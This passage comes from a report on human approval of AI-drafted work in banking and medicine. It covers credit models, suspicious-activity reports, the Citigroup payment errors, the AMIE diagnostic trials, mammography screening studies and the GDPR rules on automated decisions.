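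The evidence packet for a report should therefore link each input to the company's filings, with dates, and include a recalculation by separate software. The supervisor can then focus on questions software can't settle, such as whether 15 is a reasonable multiple for a shipping company and whether the report gives enough weight to the risks. If the supervisor rewrites the forecast, someone else should approve it, for the same reason as with an edited loan.

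An agent can also write about shipping and biotechnology on the same day, while few supervisors know both well. FINRA's *Rule 472. Communications With The Public*, a former New York Stock Exchange rule, addressed a similar problem by letting a product specialist co-approve the basic analysis when the supervisory analyst lacked the technical expertise. A firm could still do this for agents' work, and it would probably help more than adding a second general supervisor.

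The firm can withdraw or correct a published report, but it can't reverse the trades clients have already made. Someone who bought at $40 because of the $45 target may have lost money by the time the correction arrives. A short delay usually does less damage than an error, although a report on a company's morning results loses value if it waits until the next day. Firms that publish quickly need a supervisor on duty when results come out, since an approval rule is hard to follow when no approver is available.

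### A suspicious-activity report

A bank files a suspicious-activity report to tell the authorities that it suspects a customer or transaction is involved in crime, such as money laundering. American banks send these reports to FinCEN, a bureau of the Treasury. In the UK, a firm's nominated officer decides whether to report to the National Crime Agency. An agent can collect the transactions, earlier alerts and company records, then draft the report, but the bank still has to decide whether the facts are suspicious.

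Suppose a café that normally deposits £3,000 in cash a week starts depositing £9,000 a week and does so for two months. The agent finds no explanation in the account data and recommends a report. The investigator who reviews the draft should confirm that the deposits are real, look for linked accounts and consider innocent explanations. The investigator might learn from a branch note that the café took over a market stall for the summer. The investigator then recommends filing the report or closing the case, and the nominated officer decides.

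The bank can correct a wrong report, but investigators may already have acted on the original. The law also restricts what the bank may tell the customer about the report, so the café's owner has little chance to explain the stall. The approver may therefore be the last person able to notice a mistake, whereas a borrower can point out a mistake in a refusal letter.

An agent can also err by failing to report, and an approval step can easily miss that error. Suppose an agent handles 1,000 alerts and recommends 50 reports and 950 closures, and ten of the closures are wrong. If a person reviews only the recommended reports, all ten wrong closures go through. A random check of 10% of the closures would take 95 reviews and include only one of the ten on average. The bank should therefore also hold closures for review if they meet specific triggers, such as a link to a customer it has reported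 before, and keep the random check to find errors that the triggers miss.

A bank that uses an agent should also keep a record of the closures, even though FinCEN confirmed in 2025 guidance that American banks don't have to document a decision not to file. If the bank keeps only the reports, it can't look for a pattern in wrong closures.

Reports also need a different safe response from loans when nobody answers an approval request. If no loan officer answers, the bank can hold the offer until one does. Holding a report could break the law, because American banks generally have 30 days to file after they detect the relevant facts. The gate should alert a second investigator long before the deadline. It shouldn't file automatically, because the bank would then be reporting customers whose cases nobody had reviewed.

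### A credit decision

A loan officer approves loans up to a personal limit and passes larger ones to a more senior officer or a committee. The officer checks whether the borrower's income is regular and covers the repayments, and whether the bank's policy allows the loan. Once a bakery has spent its loan on a new oven, the bank can only restructure the loan or try to recover what remains. A wrong refusal can also be final in practice, because the bakery may have closed by the time anyone reconsiders, even if the law gives its owner a right to contest an automated decision.

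Tiwari (2026), in *CredWise*, describes a prototype that prepares such decisions for a person. It is a useful example because it keeps the evidence from different sources separate:

1. A statistical model estimates the probability of default from 18 facts about the borrower and the loan, such as income, existing debts and loan amount.
2. A second calculation corrects the probability, since the model's raw figures are much too high.
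3. An explanation method called SHAP estimates how much each fact raised or lowered the model's output for this applicant.
4. A search tool finds relevant sections of the lending policy, and a database tool answers questions about the loan portfolio. The database tool can read approved tables but not change them.
5. A routing agent sends each question to the right tool, and the system assembles the results into a package for the reviewer, who makes the decision.

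A passage from the policy can't change the estimated probability, so the officer can see whether a concern comes from the model or from the rules. A single fluent summary might make a policy limit and a guess by the language model look equally authoritative.

Tiwari trained the model on loans that the American lender Lending Club issued from 2007 to 2016, used loans from 2017 for validation and tested it on 56,311 loans from 2018. The system predicts default if the corrected probability of default is at least 23%.

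| What happened | Model predicted repayment | Model predicted default |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Borrower repaid | 31,102 | 16,342 |
| Borrower defaulted | 3,118 | 5,749 |

Only 26% of the borrowers whom the model marked as likely defaulters defaulted. A bank that refused all of them would turn away nearly three good borrowers for every bad one. The model predicted the outcome correctly for 65% of the loans, while a rule that predicted repayment for everyone would have been correct for 84%. That rule would identify no defaulters, but the comparison shows how little an officer should rely on the model's yes-or-no prediction.

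The probabilities are slightly more useful than the predictions. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability of default and the outcome (1 for default, 0 for repayment), so lower is better. Correcting the probabilities cut the score from 0.216 to 0.127, but giving every borrower the average default rate of 15.75% would have scored 0.133. Most of the improvement therefore came from removing the model's exaggeration, and only a little from distinguishing riskier borrowers from safer ones.

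If the approval trigger sends a person only the predicted defaults, 3,118 of the 8,867 actual defaults get no human review. The person would still have 22,091 files to read. At 32 a day, that is about 690 days of work, or roughly a year for three officers. Reviewing every file would take about 1,760 days.

The labels on the screen could also confuse an officer. CredWise labels a default probability of 15% to 30% "medium risk", but its cutoff for predicting default is 23%. Applicants at 22% and 24% therefore get the same risk level but opposite predictions. Showing the probability next to the cutoff would make it clear that the two applicants have almost the same predicted risk.

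The historical data cover only loans that Lending Club granted, so they can't show whether the people it refused would have repaid. Tiwari also left out loans without a final outcome, and the data file runs only to the end of 2018, so most of the 2018 test loans are presumably ones that borrowers repaid early or defaulted on quickly. A bank considering a five-year loan also needs to know whether the borrower is likely to keep repaying in the later years.

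The most important factor in the model was the interest rate, which Lending Club had set after assessing the borrower's risk. If an explanation lists a high rate as a reason for caution, a loan officer might mistake it for new evidence, when it largely reflects that earlier assessment. A bank assessing a new application would also have to enter a rate before deciding what to charge.

A model's explanations can stay stable even when it no longer suits its borrowers. The ranking of the most important factors was almost identical in 2017 and 2018, but by 2018 borrowers' use of their available credit had shifted sharply from the training period, with a drift score of 0.33, up from 0.10 in 2017. Officers would have seen much the same reasons in both years, so the bank has to monitor the inputs separately.

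Tiwari tested the other parts of CredWise on small sets of prepared questions. The best search method ranked the right policy section first for 26 of 28 questions, the routing agent chose the right tool in 43 of 45 cases, and the database tool answered all six of its questions correctly. Tiwari checked the complete package for only one applicant, confirming that all the parts were present but not testing whether it would help anyone decide. No loan officers took part, so the tests could not measure a catch rate or false-rejection rate.

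That applicant's case shows why the second step is necessary. The model's raw probability of default was 90%, and the corrected figure was 61%. The package contained both, along with four facts that raised the risk, three that lowered it, two policy passages and some figures for context. An officer who saw the raw probability first would probably struggle to consider the case with an open mind.

A system like this wouldn't catch the mistake in the bakery's loan. If an earlier agent had counted the insurance payout as income, the model would treat the inflated income as correct, and the explanation might list it as a point in the bakery's favour.

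### When lenders overrule the model

Whether officers should be free to overrule a model depends on what information they have that it lacks. In *Machine + Man*, Costello, Down and Mehta (2020) tested this with a field experiment that predates today's agents. Some randomly chosen lenders got a slider to adjust a machine-generated credit recommendation. On average, this discretion improved lending outcomes, which suggests that the lenders were adding information the model didn't have.

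Newer work shows that people can also do worse than a machine. In *Rise of the Machines*, Jansen, Nguyen and Shams studied a car-loan company that randomly assigned applications to human or automated underwriting. The automated loans were about 10% more profitable and had a default rate about 7% lower. The human underwriters made the decision themselves instead of correcting a machine's draft, so the result doesn't contradict the earlier experiment. Still, it gives reason not to assume that an experienced underwriter's judgment will improve a loan decision.

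A bank can let loan officers override the model if they give a reason based on evidence outside it, such as "The branch manager saw the new ovens running" rather than "the score looks harsh". It can then compare the default rate on those loans with the rate expected by chance. In the CredWise test, 26% of the predicted defaulters did default. If an officer approves 1,000 similar applicants against the model's prediction and 150 default, the officer is choosing better than chance, which would give about 260 defaults. Whether the loans make money still depends on the interest and the losses.

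Overrides that refuse a loan are harder to judge than those that grant one, because refused applicants leave no repayment record. An officer could turn away hundreds of applicants who would have repaid and still appear prudent, because they have no loan to default on. The bank could have a second officer reconsider these refusals and grant some of the loans. If those borrowers repay at the usual rate, the first officer is probably too strict.

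### Three approval failures at Citigroup

Three incidents at the American bank Citigroup show how approval can fail. AI agents caused none of them, but an agent's draft could go through a similar approval screen.

In August 2020, Citigroup was handling payments on a loan to the cosmetics company Revlon. It meant to pass on about $7.8 million in interest to the lenders, but also sent them nearly $900 million of its own money, as if Revlon were repaying the loan. One person had entered the transaction, a second had checked it and a third had given final approval. To keep the principal inside the bank, they had to change three settings in the software. According to the court that later heard the case, all three people believed that changing one was enough.

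A warning did appear that funds would leave the bank, but it didn't help because the interest was supposed to leave. A warning that $900 million was about to go out would have been much harder to accept. Some lenders returned the money, but others kept about $500 million. A court at first ruled that they could, even though everyone agreed the payment was a mistake. Citigroup won on appeal only in September 2022, two years after the payment.

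In May 2022, a trader at Citigroup in London wanted to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million. According to the UK regulators, he put the amount in the wrong field and created a basket worth $444 billion. The bank's controls blocked $255 billion of it, but the rest went to a trading algorithm, which sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the order.

The software had shown the trader a pop-up with 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling, and he could dismiss them all without reading them. An evidence packet can fail in the same way if an agent lists 40 minor doubts about a loan in the same type size, because the officer may never reach the one about the insurance payout. Preventing some errors shouldn't depend on anyone's attention. A firm limit on basket size would have stopped the whole order, whatever the trader clicked. The regulators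 fined the bank a total of about £62 million in 2024.

The third incident did no lasting damage. In April 2024, Citigroup credited a customer's account with $81 trillion instead of $280, the Financial Times reported in February 2025. An employee had entered the payment on a rarely used backup screen, where the amount field was pre-filled with zeros that the user had to delete. A second employee checked the payment and missed the error. A third noticed a problem with the bank's account balances about 90 minutes after the payment went through, and the bank reversed the payment within hours.

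The first two employees saw the payment screen, while the third saw what the payment had done to the bank's balances. It also helped that the money hadn't left the bank, so the payment could still be reversed. A similar check of total outgoing money might have stopped the Revlon payment if the bank had run it before releasing the money.

Near misses like this are worth studying even when nobody loses money, because they show which errors get past the approvers. The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026) reports that the FCA wants firms' incident reporting to cover significant AI failures and near misses. For an approval gate, a near miss would include a wrong draft that an officer approved but a later check stopped.

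### What a second approver adds

Suppose two loan officers each catch 60% of wrong drafts. If their errors are independent, the second catches 60% of the 40% that the first misses, so together they catch

1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 84%

Independence means that the second officer is as likely to catch an error the first missed as any other error. This is rarely true. Suppose half of the errors are easy, such as a missing signature, and each officer catches 90% of these. The other half are hard, such as the insurance payout, and each officer catches 30%. Each still catches 60% overall, but most of the errors the first officer misses are hard, so the second catches less than 60% of those.

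| The officers' errors | Share of the first officer's misses that the second catches | Caught by the two together |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Independent | 60% | 84% |
| Half easy, half hard | 37.5% | 75% |
| The same | 0% | 60% |

The Revlon payment is an example of the last row. The approvers shared a mistaken belief about the software, so a fourth person with the same training might well have approved it too. Approvers may also read less carefully because they know a colleague will check the file or already has. Each then catches less than 60%, and the pair could do worse than one careful officer.

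Whether a second approver is worth paying for can depend on this difference. In the earlier lending example, 4% of drafts were wrong, each wrong draft cost £5,000 and a review cost £20. If a second officer reviews every draft that the first releases, the extra time and false rejections cost about £33 per case. With independent errors, the second officer prevents losses of £48 per case. If half the errors are easy to catch and half are hard to catch, the second officer prevents only £30 per case, which is less than the second review costs.

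Banks can make the two officers' errors more independent by giving each officer different work. For the bakery, the first could review the draft and its evidence packet, while the second works out the regular income from the bank statements without seeing the draft or the first officer's answer. For a large payment, one person could check the instruction and another could check the total about to leave the bank.

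## Approving a diagnosis before it is acted on

A clinic can often learn whether its approvers were right much sooner than a bank can, because a test, a specialist or the patient's recovery can show within weeks what the patient had. Medical researchers have therefore been able to measure more directly how well approval works, although mostly with actors playing patients or with written cases.

### The trial of guardrailed AMIE

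Guardrailed AMIE, which the invented clinic's agent is modelled on, talks with the patient in three phases. It first asks broadly about symptoms and history. Once it has a provisional list of diagnoses, it asks questions that help tell them apart. It then summarises what it has learned and invites the patient to correct it. The agent that removes medical advice from the replies can rewrite each one up to three times.

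The note for the physician follows a four-part format that doctors already use: what the patient reports, what anyone has measured or observed, the likely diagnoses and the plan. The reviewing physician sees the whole conversation beside the note and the draft message. Vedadi and colleagues designed the screen with ten outpatient physicians.

Researchers tested AMIE on 60 invented patients. Actors played each patient three times, once with AMIE, once with an early-career physician, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. Like AMIE, the human clinicians had to withhold advice and draft a note and a message. Twenty physicians with more experience then reviewed the drafts without knowing whether a person or AMIE had written them, and a separate panel of physicians rated the results.

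| Measure | AMIE | Early-career physicians | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conversations without individual medical advice | 90.0% | 71.7% | 91.7% |
| Warning signs covered | 64.2% | 40.0% | 51.7% |
| First diagnosis correct, by automated grading | 81.7% | 53.3% | 63.3% |
| Messages the reviewer released, with or without edits | 93.3% | 80.0% | 93.3% |
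| Cases where the reviewer's edits improved the diagnosis | 6.7% | 20.0% | 16.7% |

The last row matters most for final-decision approval. The reviewers' edits improved AMIE's diagnoses in 4 of the 60 cases and made them worse in 13, even though AMIE's first diagnosis was wrong in about 11 cases and so left errors to correct. Regression to the mean may be part of the explanation, because a good draft has more room to get worse than a poor one. Many edits also had purposes that a measure of diagnostic quality doesn't capture, such as shortening AMIE's long notes or adding advice on when to seek urgent care.

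The reviewers did consistently correct details that AMIE had invented or misremembered. Some of these mistakes mattered. In one case, AMIE overlooked the patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and so rated an inflamed gallbladder as less likely. A reviewer who read only the note would find the diagnosis consistent with it, as in the case of the man with chest pain.

Reading the conversation doesn't give a reviewer the information they need if the agent never asked the right question. AMIE covered more warning signs than either human group but still left out about a third of them. Nobody expects a good clinician to ask about every one, but a reviewer who wanted a missing answer could only decline to send the message and arrange a follow-up consultation. In interviews, reviewers said they wanted more ways to contact the patient. A clinic could let them send one or two questions and hold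 the case until the patient replies.

Reviewing AMIE's work took about 40% less time than physicians had spent on a full text consultation in an earlier study. At that rate, a physician who could complete 42 ten-minute consultations in a seven-hour day could instead review 70. However, the two times come from separate studies, and reviewers described the work as demanding. They also spent slightly longer on AMIE's drafts than on those written by people, probably because AMIE wrote more.

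The trial is better evidence about the reviewers than about how AMIE compares with clinicians. Those clinicians were doing an unfamiliar job, without training, under rules written for an AI. Vedadi and colleagues say the results probably understate what clinicians can do. The reviewers had no special training either, so practice might make their edits more useful, but a clinic that adopted the design now would also start with untrained reviewers.

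### AMIE with real patients

In its first trial with real patients, AMIE gave them possible diagnoses without a clinician approving them first. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) describes how 100 patients of a Boston primary care clinic chatted with AMIE up to five days before an urgent appointment. AMIE reminded them to discuss the possible diagnoses with their clinician, who was supposed to receive the conversation and a summary before the visit.

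A physician watched each conversation live, could stop it, and spoke with the patient straight afterwards, rather than approving a message later. This takes at least as much of a physician's time as the conversation itself. No supervisor had to stop any of the 100 conversations, but that result is still compatible with a true rate of needed stops of up to about 3%, or six a day in a clinic with 200 conversations a day.

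The supervisors did correct or clarify some points. The preprint mentions three such remarks, including one about a past operation that AMIE had described as upcoming. According to Schaekermann's *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships* (2026), The Lancet published the peer-reviewed version in October 2026. TechTarget's *Google AI chatbot performs well in primary care settings* reports one hallucination and five clinical clarifications from that version. It also mentions a patient who seemed more anxious after AMIE listed lymphoma, a blood cancer, as a possibility. Guardrailed AMIE would have withheld that possibility.

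For the 98 patients who went to their appointments, three physicians checked the medical records eight weeks later to establish the final diagnosis. AMIE had ranked it first in 56% of cases, among its first three suggestions in 75%, and somewhere on its list in 90%. Blinded raters found no significant difference between AMIE and the clinicians in the quality of their diagnoses, or in whether their treatment plans were appropriate and safe, but rated the clinicians' plans as more practical and more cost-effective.

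Many of the clinicians had seen AMIE's suggestions, so this wasn't a comparison between AI and unaided clinicians. In 52 of the 98 cases, the final diagnosis rested on a clinician's judgment, with no test to confirm it. If AMIE suggested a muscle strain in one of those cases and the clinician then wrote down "muscle strain", AMIE got credit for a correct diagnosis. Its accuracy was still high in the 46 cases with a confirming test, though it tended to be somewhat lower.

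In 16 of the 60 surveys they completed, clinicians reported having had no chance to look at the conversation or summary before the visit. Research staff had to store the files securely and email them, which took time. An approval gate would at least have shown which files nobody had opened.

The clinic's staff had already screened out emergencies, and the study excluded pregnant patients and anyone seeking mental health care. Participants needed a computer because AMIE didn't run on phones. The man with chest pain might never have reached AMIE in this study, because a nurse who heard about the stairs would probably have sent him to an emergency department.

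A larger trial could show whether AMIE improves care. In *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care*, Schaekermann and Chen (2026) announced a randomised comparison with standard practice at Included Health, an American provider. The trial was still running in August 2026.

The best randomised evidence on AI history-taking comes from the Chinese trial mentioned earlier, in which specialists received a chatbot's assessment before seeing the patient. *Generative AI for Establishing the Chief Complaint*, a review, reports that among the 2,069 participants, consultations averaged 3.14 minutes when patients had used the chatbot unassisted and 4.41 minutes when they had not used it. Patients who used the chatbot also found communication easier. Because the specialists also met the patients, they could still learn in conversation what the AI's report had left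 out.

### X-ray reports that a radiologist signs

A radiologist who signs an AI-drafted report has an advantage over AMIE's reviewers because the original image is on the screen. The radiologist can look for a collapsed lung even if the draft doesn't mention the lungs.

Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues studied this arrangement in routine work at Northwestern Medicine, a hospital group in Illinois (*Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting*, 2025). They compared nearly 12,000 X-ray reports that radiologists wrote using an AI draft with the same number written without one. The average time per report fell from 189 to 160 seconds. Other radiologists reviewed 800 of the reports and found no significant difference in clinical accuracy or text quality.

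A radiologist who reads 100 X-rays a day and saves 29 seconds on each gains about 49 minutes. That is useful, but much less than an AI could save by working alone. The study also wasn't randomised, so the two sets of X-rays may have differed in ways that affected the times.

AI drafts saved more time in an experiment by Hong and colleagues (2025), published in Radiology. Five radiologists read 758 chest X-rays with and without the drafts, which cut their average reading time from 34 to 20 seconds. They also detected more of some abnormalities, including 87% of problems in the lining of the lungs with drafts, compared with 78% without. The time savings may have been larger than at Northwestern partly because readers in an experiment don't have to answer the telephone or look up old scans.

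In both studies, radiologists worked faster without an obvious loss of quality. Neither study shows how often they would catch rare errors. These errors are a particular concern when the draft lists no abnormalities, because the radiologist has no specific finding to check.

### Breast screening with fewer readings

Many European countries have two radiologists read each screening mammogram, so a hospital can use AI to save time and still have a radiologist read every scan. MASAI, a Swedish trial with about 106,000 women, tested this. In the AI group, software gave each mammogram a risk score. One radiologist read those with lower scores, and two read those with the highest. The radiologists saw the score and, for riskier scans, marks on suspicious areas. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI.

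| Result | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers that appeared between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Hernström and colleagues (2025) reported the first two results in The Lancet Digital Health, and Gommers and colleagues (2026) reported the rest in The Lancet. Finding more cancers isn't always good, because some grow so slowly that they would never have harmed the woman, and treating them does harm. Fewer cancers appearing between screenings would suggest that the extra detections included dangerous ones. The rate of these cancers was 12% lower with AI, but the difference could be due to chance. The trial does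 show that the rate wasn't meaningfully worse, even though radiologists did 44% fewer readings.

This is a good example of a risk-based trigger. The AI determines how much human attention each case gets, and a person still reads every scan. The study used one software product in one country with experienced radiologists, so another hospital should check its own results before halving the number of readings.

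*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes PRAIM, a German study of more than 460,000 women and 119 radiologists. Two radiologists still read every scan. The AI software labelled scans that looked clearly normal, and it gave a warning if a radiologist marked a scan as normal that it had rated highly suspicious. Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, and they called back about the same share of women for more tests in both groups.

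The software showed warnings on 3,959 scans. The radiologists reconsidered 1,077 of these, and 204 of the women had breast cancer. That is about 12% of the cancers found in the AI group, although the second radiologist might have spotted some of them anyway. Radiologists also found 20 cancers in scans that the software had labelled normal. The radiologists and the software missed different cancers, so a second reader is useful. Because the radiologists chose when to use the software, the comparison is less reliable than MASAI's, despite statistical adjustments.

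### When the clinician decides and the AI checks

Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, reverses the usual order of approval by having an AI tool check the clinician's work. Clinicians see the patient and enter their findings, diagnosis and treatment in the medical record. The tool, called AI Consult and based on an OpenAI model, checks the entries at set points in the visit, but the clinician still makes the decision. A green light means the tool found no problem, yellow gives advice that the clinician may open, and red requires the clinician to read a warning.

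Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied 39,849 visits at 15 clinics where some clinicians had a tool called AI Consult and others didn't. Physicians who reviewed a sample of the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with the tool. Patients' reports of whether they felt better did not differ significantly between the groups.

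Clinicians had to use the tool properly for it to have this effect, and Penda coached them and tracked how often they acted on warnings. By the end of the study, clinicians with AI Consult left red warnings unresolved in about 20% of visits, down from 35–40% at the start. OpenAI staff took part in the research, so an independent trial would be useful.

As in the clinic's six-minute review, the clinician commits to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's opinion. If a Penda clinician recorded "tightness on climbing stairs" and then entered "acid reflux", the tool could respond with a red warning. If the clinician forgot to record that the tightness came on when climbing stairs, the tool would have no basis for a warning. Penda's approach also doesn't save the clinician time, because the clinician still does the whole consultation. It suits a clinic that has enough staff and wants fewer errors,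 whereas AMIE is meant for places that can't see all their patients.

### Whether the physician's sign-off improves accuracy

In tests with simulated patients or past records, AI alone now often does at least as well as physicians. Science Media Centre Spain's *Two AI models demonstrate their potential for patient management* (2026) reports that MIRA, an agent that works in electronic health records, reached nearly 88% diagnostic accuracy, against 78% for a panel of physicians. *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* found that a version of AMIE that follows patients over several visits did no worse than 21 primary care physicians in any area across 100 simulated cases.

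Whether sign-off still improves accuracy depends on two rates. Let a be the share of the AI's diagnoses that are right. Let c be the share of its wrong diagnoses that the physician replaces with the right one, and f the share of its right diagnoses that the physician replaces with a wrong one. After sign-off, the share of right diagnoses is a(1−f) + (1−a)c. This is higher than a only if

c/f > a/(1−a)

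Suppose a physician wrongly overrides 3% of the AI's correct diagnoses. If the AI is right 80% of the time, she has to correct more than 12% of its errors to improve overall accuracy. If it is right 95% of the time, she has to correct more than 57%. At 99%, she would lower accuracy even if she corrected every error. If a clinic installs a better model, the same physicians, working just as carefully, may therefore begin to make diagnoses less accurate than the model's alone.

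In several experiments, a model alone did better than clinicians who could use it. The best known is the trial of physicians by Goh and colleagues, and two studies from 2025 found the same result. *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models* (McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues) used 302 difficult cases from a medical journal and counted how often the right diagnosis was among the first ten suggestions. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues) scored clinicians' reasoning on written cases.

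| Experiment | Clinicians without AI | Clinicians with AI | AI alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| McDuff and colleagues | 33.6% | 51.7% | 59.1% |
| Everett and colleagues | 75% | 82% to 85% | 90% |

In both experiments, AI improved the clinicians' performance, but they missed some of the benefit because they rejected or overlooked some of its good suggestions. In the second, they scored 85% when they saw the AI's opinion first and 82% when they gave their own first. Both groups then got a summary of where the two opinions agreed and differed, which may explain why they came fairly close to the AI's score. The clinicians in the trial by Goh and colleagues had only an ordinary chatbot, which they could use however they liked.

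People can also improve the diagnoses of an AI that is more accurate than they are. In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, Zöller and colleagues (2025) combined diagnoses from physicians and five language models for more than 2,000 written cases. The combinations were more accurate than groups of physicians or groups of models alone, because physicians and models made different errors. When all the models missed a diagnosis, a physician often got it right. But a formula combined the answers, so nobody had to decide whether to overrule the AI. Physicians who approve an AI's diagnoses must decide this for each case, and the results for guardrailed AMIE suggest that they find it hard.

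Whether people and AI do better together also depends on the task. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, analysed 106 experiments from many fields. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. They tended to do better than either alone when people were better than the AI at the task, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Written cases with one right answer are close to what language models do best, but decisions about how to manage a patient are less clear-cut. In another trial by Goh and colleagues, *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025), 92 physicians answered questions about such decisions. Those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than those without, and about the same as GPT-4 alone.

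There may be even more room for improvement when a generalist approves the diagnosis in a specialist's case. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, general cardiologists assessed real patients from a specialist heart clinic, using the original test results, with or without AMIE's report. Heart specialists found clinically significant errors in 13% of assessments with AMIE and 24% without. The comparison supports giving generalists help from AI, but it doesn't show whether they improved on AMIE's report.

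An AI's lead in one kind of test may not extend to others. *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), from the New York hospital system Mount Sinai, reports that ChatGPT Health may fail to direct users to emergency care in many serious cases. For the man with chest pain, recognising an emergency matters more than naming the exact disease. Agents that must choose which examinations to order can also be much less accurate than models given a complete case. The agent that Zhang and colleagues tested on hospital records was right only 55.6% of the time. Using their guideline checker to pick the best of several attempts raised this to 77.5%, so a clinic may be able to remove many errors before a physician sees the draft.

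Accuracy also treats all errors as equal. Suppose a physician changes five of an AI's correct diagnoses of reflux to "possible angina, heart tracing needed today", and one wrong diagnosis of reflux to angina. The final diagnoses are less accurate than the AI's, but the five errors lead only to unnecessary tests, while the one correction may save a life. A clinic should therefore count dangerous misses separately from other errors before it decides that its physicians do more harm than good. It could then ask them to focus on ruling out dangerous causes and leave the wording of harmless diagnoses alone.

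### What a written case leaves out

A physician in the room notices how a patient walks and breathes, and whether he is in pain. Palepu and Schaekermann (2026), in *Advancing AMIE towards expert-level audio-visual clinical consultations*, point out that all of this is lost in text, and that people with limited digital or health literacy find it harder to describe symptoms in writing. A patient who types "burning tightness" may be grey and sweating, and neither the agent nor the physician who approves its message would know.

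Video can restore part of it. In 300 consultations with actors, Palepu and Schaekermann compared text-only AMIE, physicians on video, and a version of AMIE that watches and listens to the patient. Raters judged video AMIE to be about as good as the physicians overall, and better at drawing out physical signs and guiding patients through simple examinations. But actors can't fake every illness, and the system still made occasional errors of perception. A camera also can't take blood pressure, press on an abdomen or record the heart's electrical activity. For the man with chest pain, the approver should probably reject the draft and get him examined.

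Text can record a patient's preferences only if someone asks about them. Suppose the physician decides that the man should go to hospital today, but the man looks after his wife, who has dementia and can't be left alone. A message that ignores this is medically correct, but he may not act on it. The physician has to find out what he is willing to do and explain the danger of waiting, and someone may have to arrange care for his wife. In the Boston study, clinicians did better than AMIE on practicality and cost, which suggests that it helps to know the patient's circumstances and the local services.

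Plans are also harder than diagnoses for both AI and humans. In the guardrailed AMIE trial, AMIE's plans covered only 38.5% of the recommended next steps, as graded automatically, and the two human groups did slightly worse. The reviewers' edits tended to improve the follow-up advice but didn't reliably improve the diagnoses. This is some reason to direct a reviewer's time towards the plan.

Someone also has to make sure the plan is carried out. If the physician sends the man for a heart tracing, the approval gate will record a signed message and close the case, whether or not the man goes. The clinic's software should keep the case open, name the person responsible, and alert them if no result has arrived by the evening.

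## Meeting the legal test for a human decision

If the lending bank keeps one officer for all 240 daily drafts, he has two minutes for each. His name is on every file, but the decisions may still count as automated in law. That depends on which law applies, because legislators wrote the tests for different purposes. Data protection law concerns how an organisation reached a decision about a particular person, American medical device law concerns what a software maker intends its product to do, and financial regulation concerns how a firm runs its business.

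### A score that is already the decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Companies don't have this right, so it would cover the bakery's owner applying for the loan as a sole trader, but not a limited company applying for the same loan.

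In December 2023, the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), limited lenders' apparent ability to avoid the rule on "solely" automated decisions by having an employee sign. The case, *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA judgment, began when a lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. When she asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her, it gave her the score and a general account of its method but kept the individual factors and their weights secret. It also argued that its business customers made the decisions.

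The Court held that the score was itself a decision under Article 22, because it played a "determining role" in whether the bank granted credit. It relied on the German court's finding that banks refused a consumer loan in almost all cases where the score was too low. The Court reasoned that if the score counted only as preparation, firms could avoid Article 22 by dividing the work between two companies. The applicant would also have nobody to ask for an explanation, since SCHUFA wouldn't have to give her one and the bank generally wouldn't have the information.

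The ruling's scope is unclear. As a commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023) points out, the less obvious question was whether a score could be a decision, and the Court answered it using the German court's description of what lenders do. The Court didn't set a percentage of cases in which lenders must follow a score for it to count as a decision, so a bank whose officers depart from the score in one case in five can't be sure whether the ruling applies. According to Michalsons, the case then went back to the court in Wiesbaden, which had to decide whether a German exemption allows this kind of scoring.

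If a bank buys its lending chain from a vendor and its officers nearly always follow the recommendation, the vendor is probably in SCHUFA's position. If the bank runs the chain itself, only one company is involved, and the question is whether an officer's approval is enough to make the bank's decision not solely automated.

A high rate of agreement doesn't show whether an officer's review is real. Suppose an officer confirms 990 of the 1,000 refusals that the chain recommends and overturns ten. If the chain was wrong 12 times and all ten overturned refusals were errors, he caught most of its errors. If it was wrong 40 times, he caught a quarter at best. He agreed with the chain 99% of the time in both cases, so a bank that wants to show real review also needs evidence of the share of errors he catches.

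The SCHUFA judgment doesn't explain what a human review must involve, but guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities endorsed in 2018 partly do. They say the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data, and that a token gesture isn't enough. A Dutch case about Uber is closer to an approval gate, because people took part in the decisions. Uber had closed drivers' accounts on suspicion of fraud and said that its employees had reviewed the cases. In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal held that Uber hadn't shown that this involvement was more than symbolic.

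The CJEU described Article 22 as prohibiting automated decisions in principle, with exceptions where the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, where EU or national law authorises it, or where the person has explicitly consented. A lender that relies on the contract or on consent must at least let the applicant obtain human intervention, give their own view and contest the result. Even under an exception, an automated decision can't be based on health data without explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. A clinic whose physicians only click "approve" therefore has fewer ways to make its process lawful than a bank has.

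### "Meaningful human involvement" in the UK

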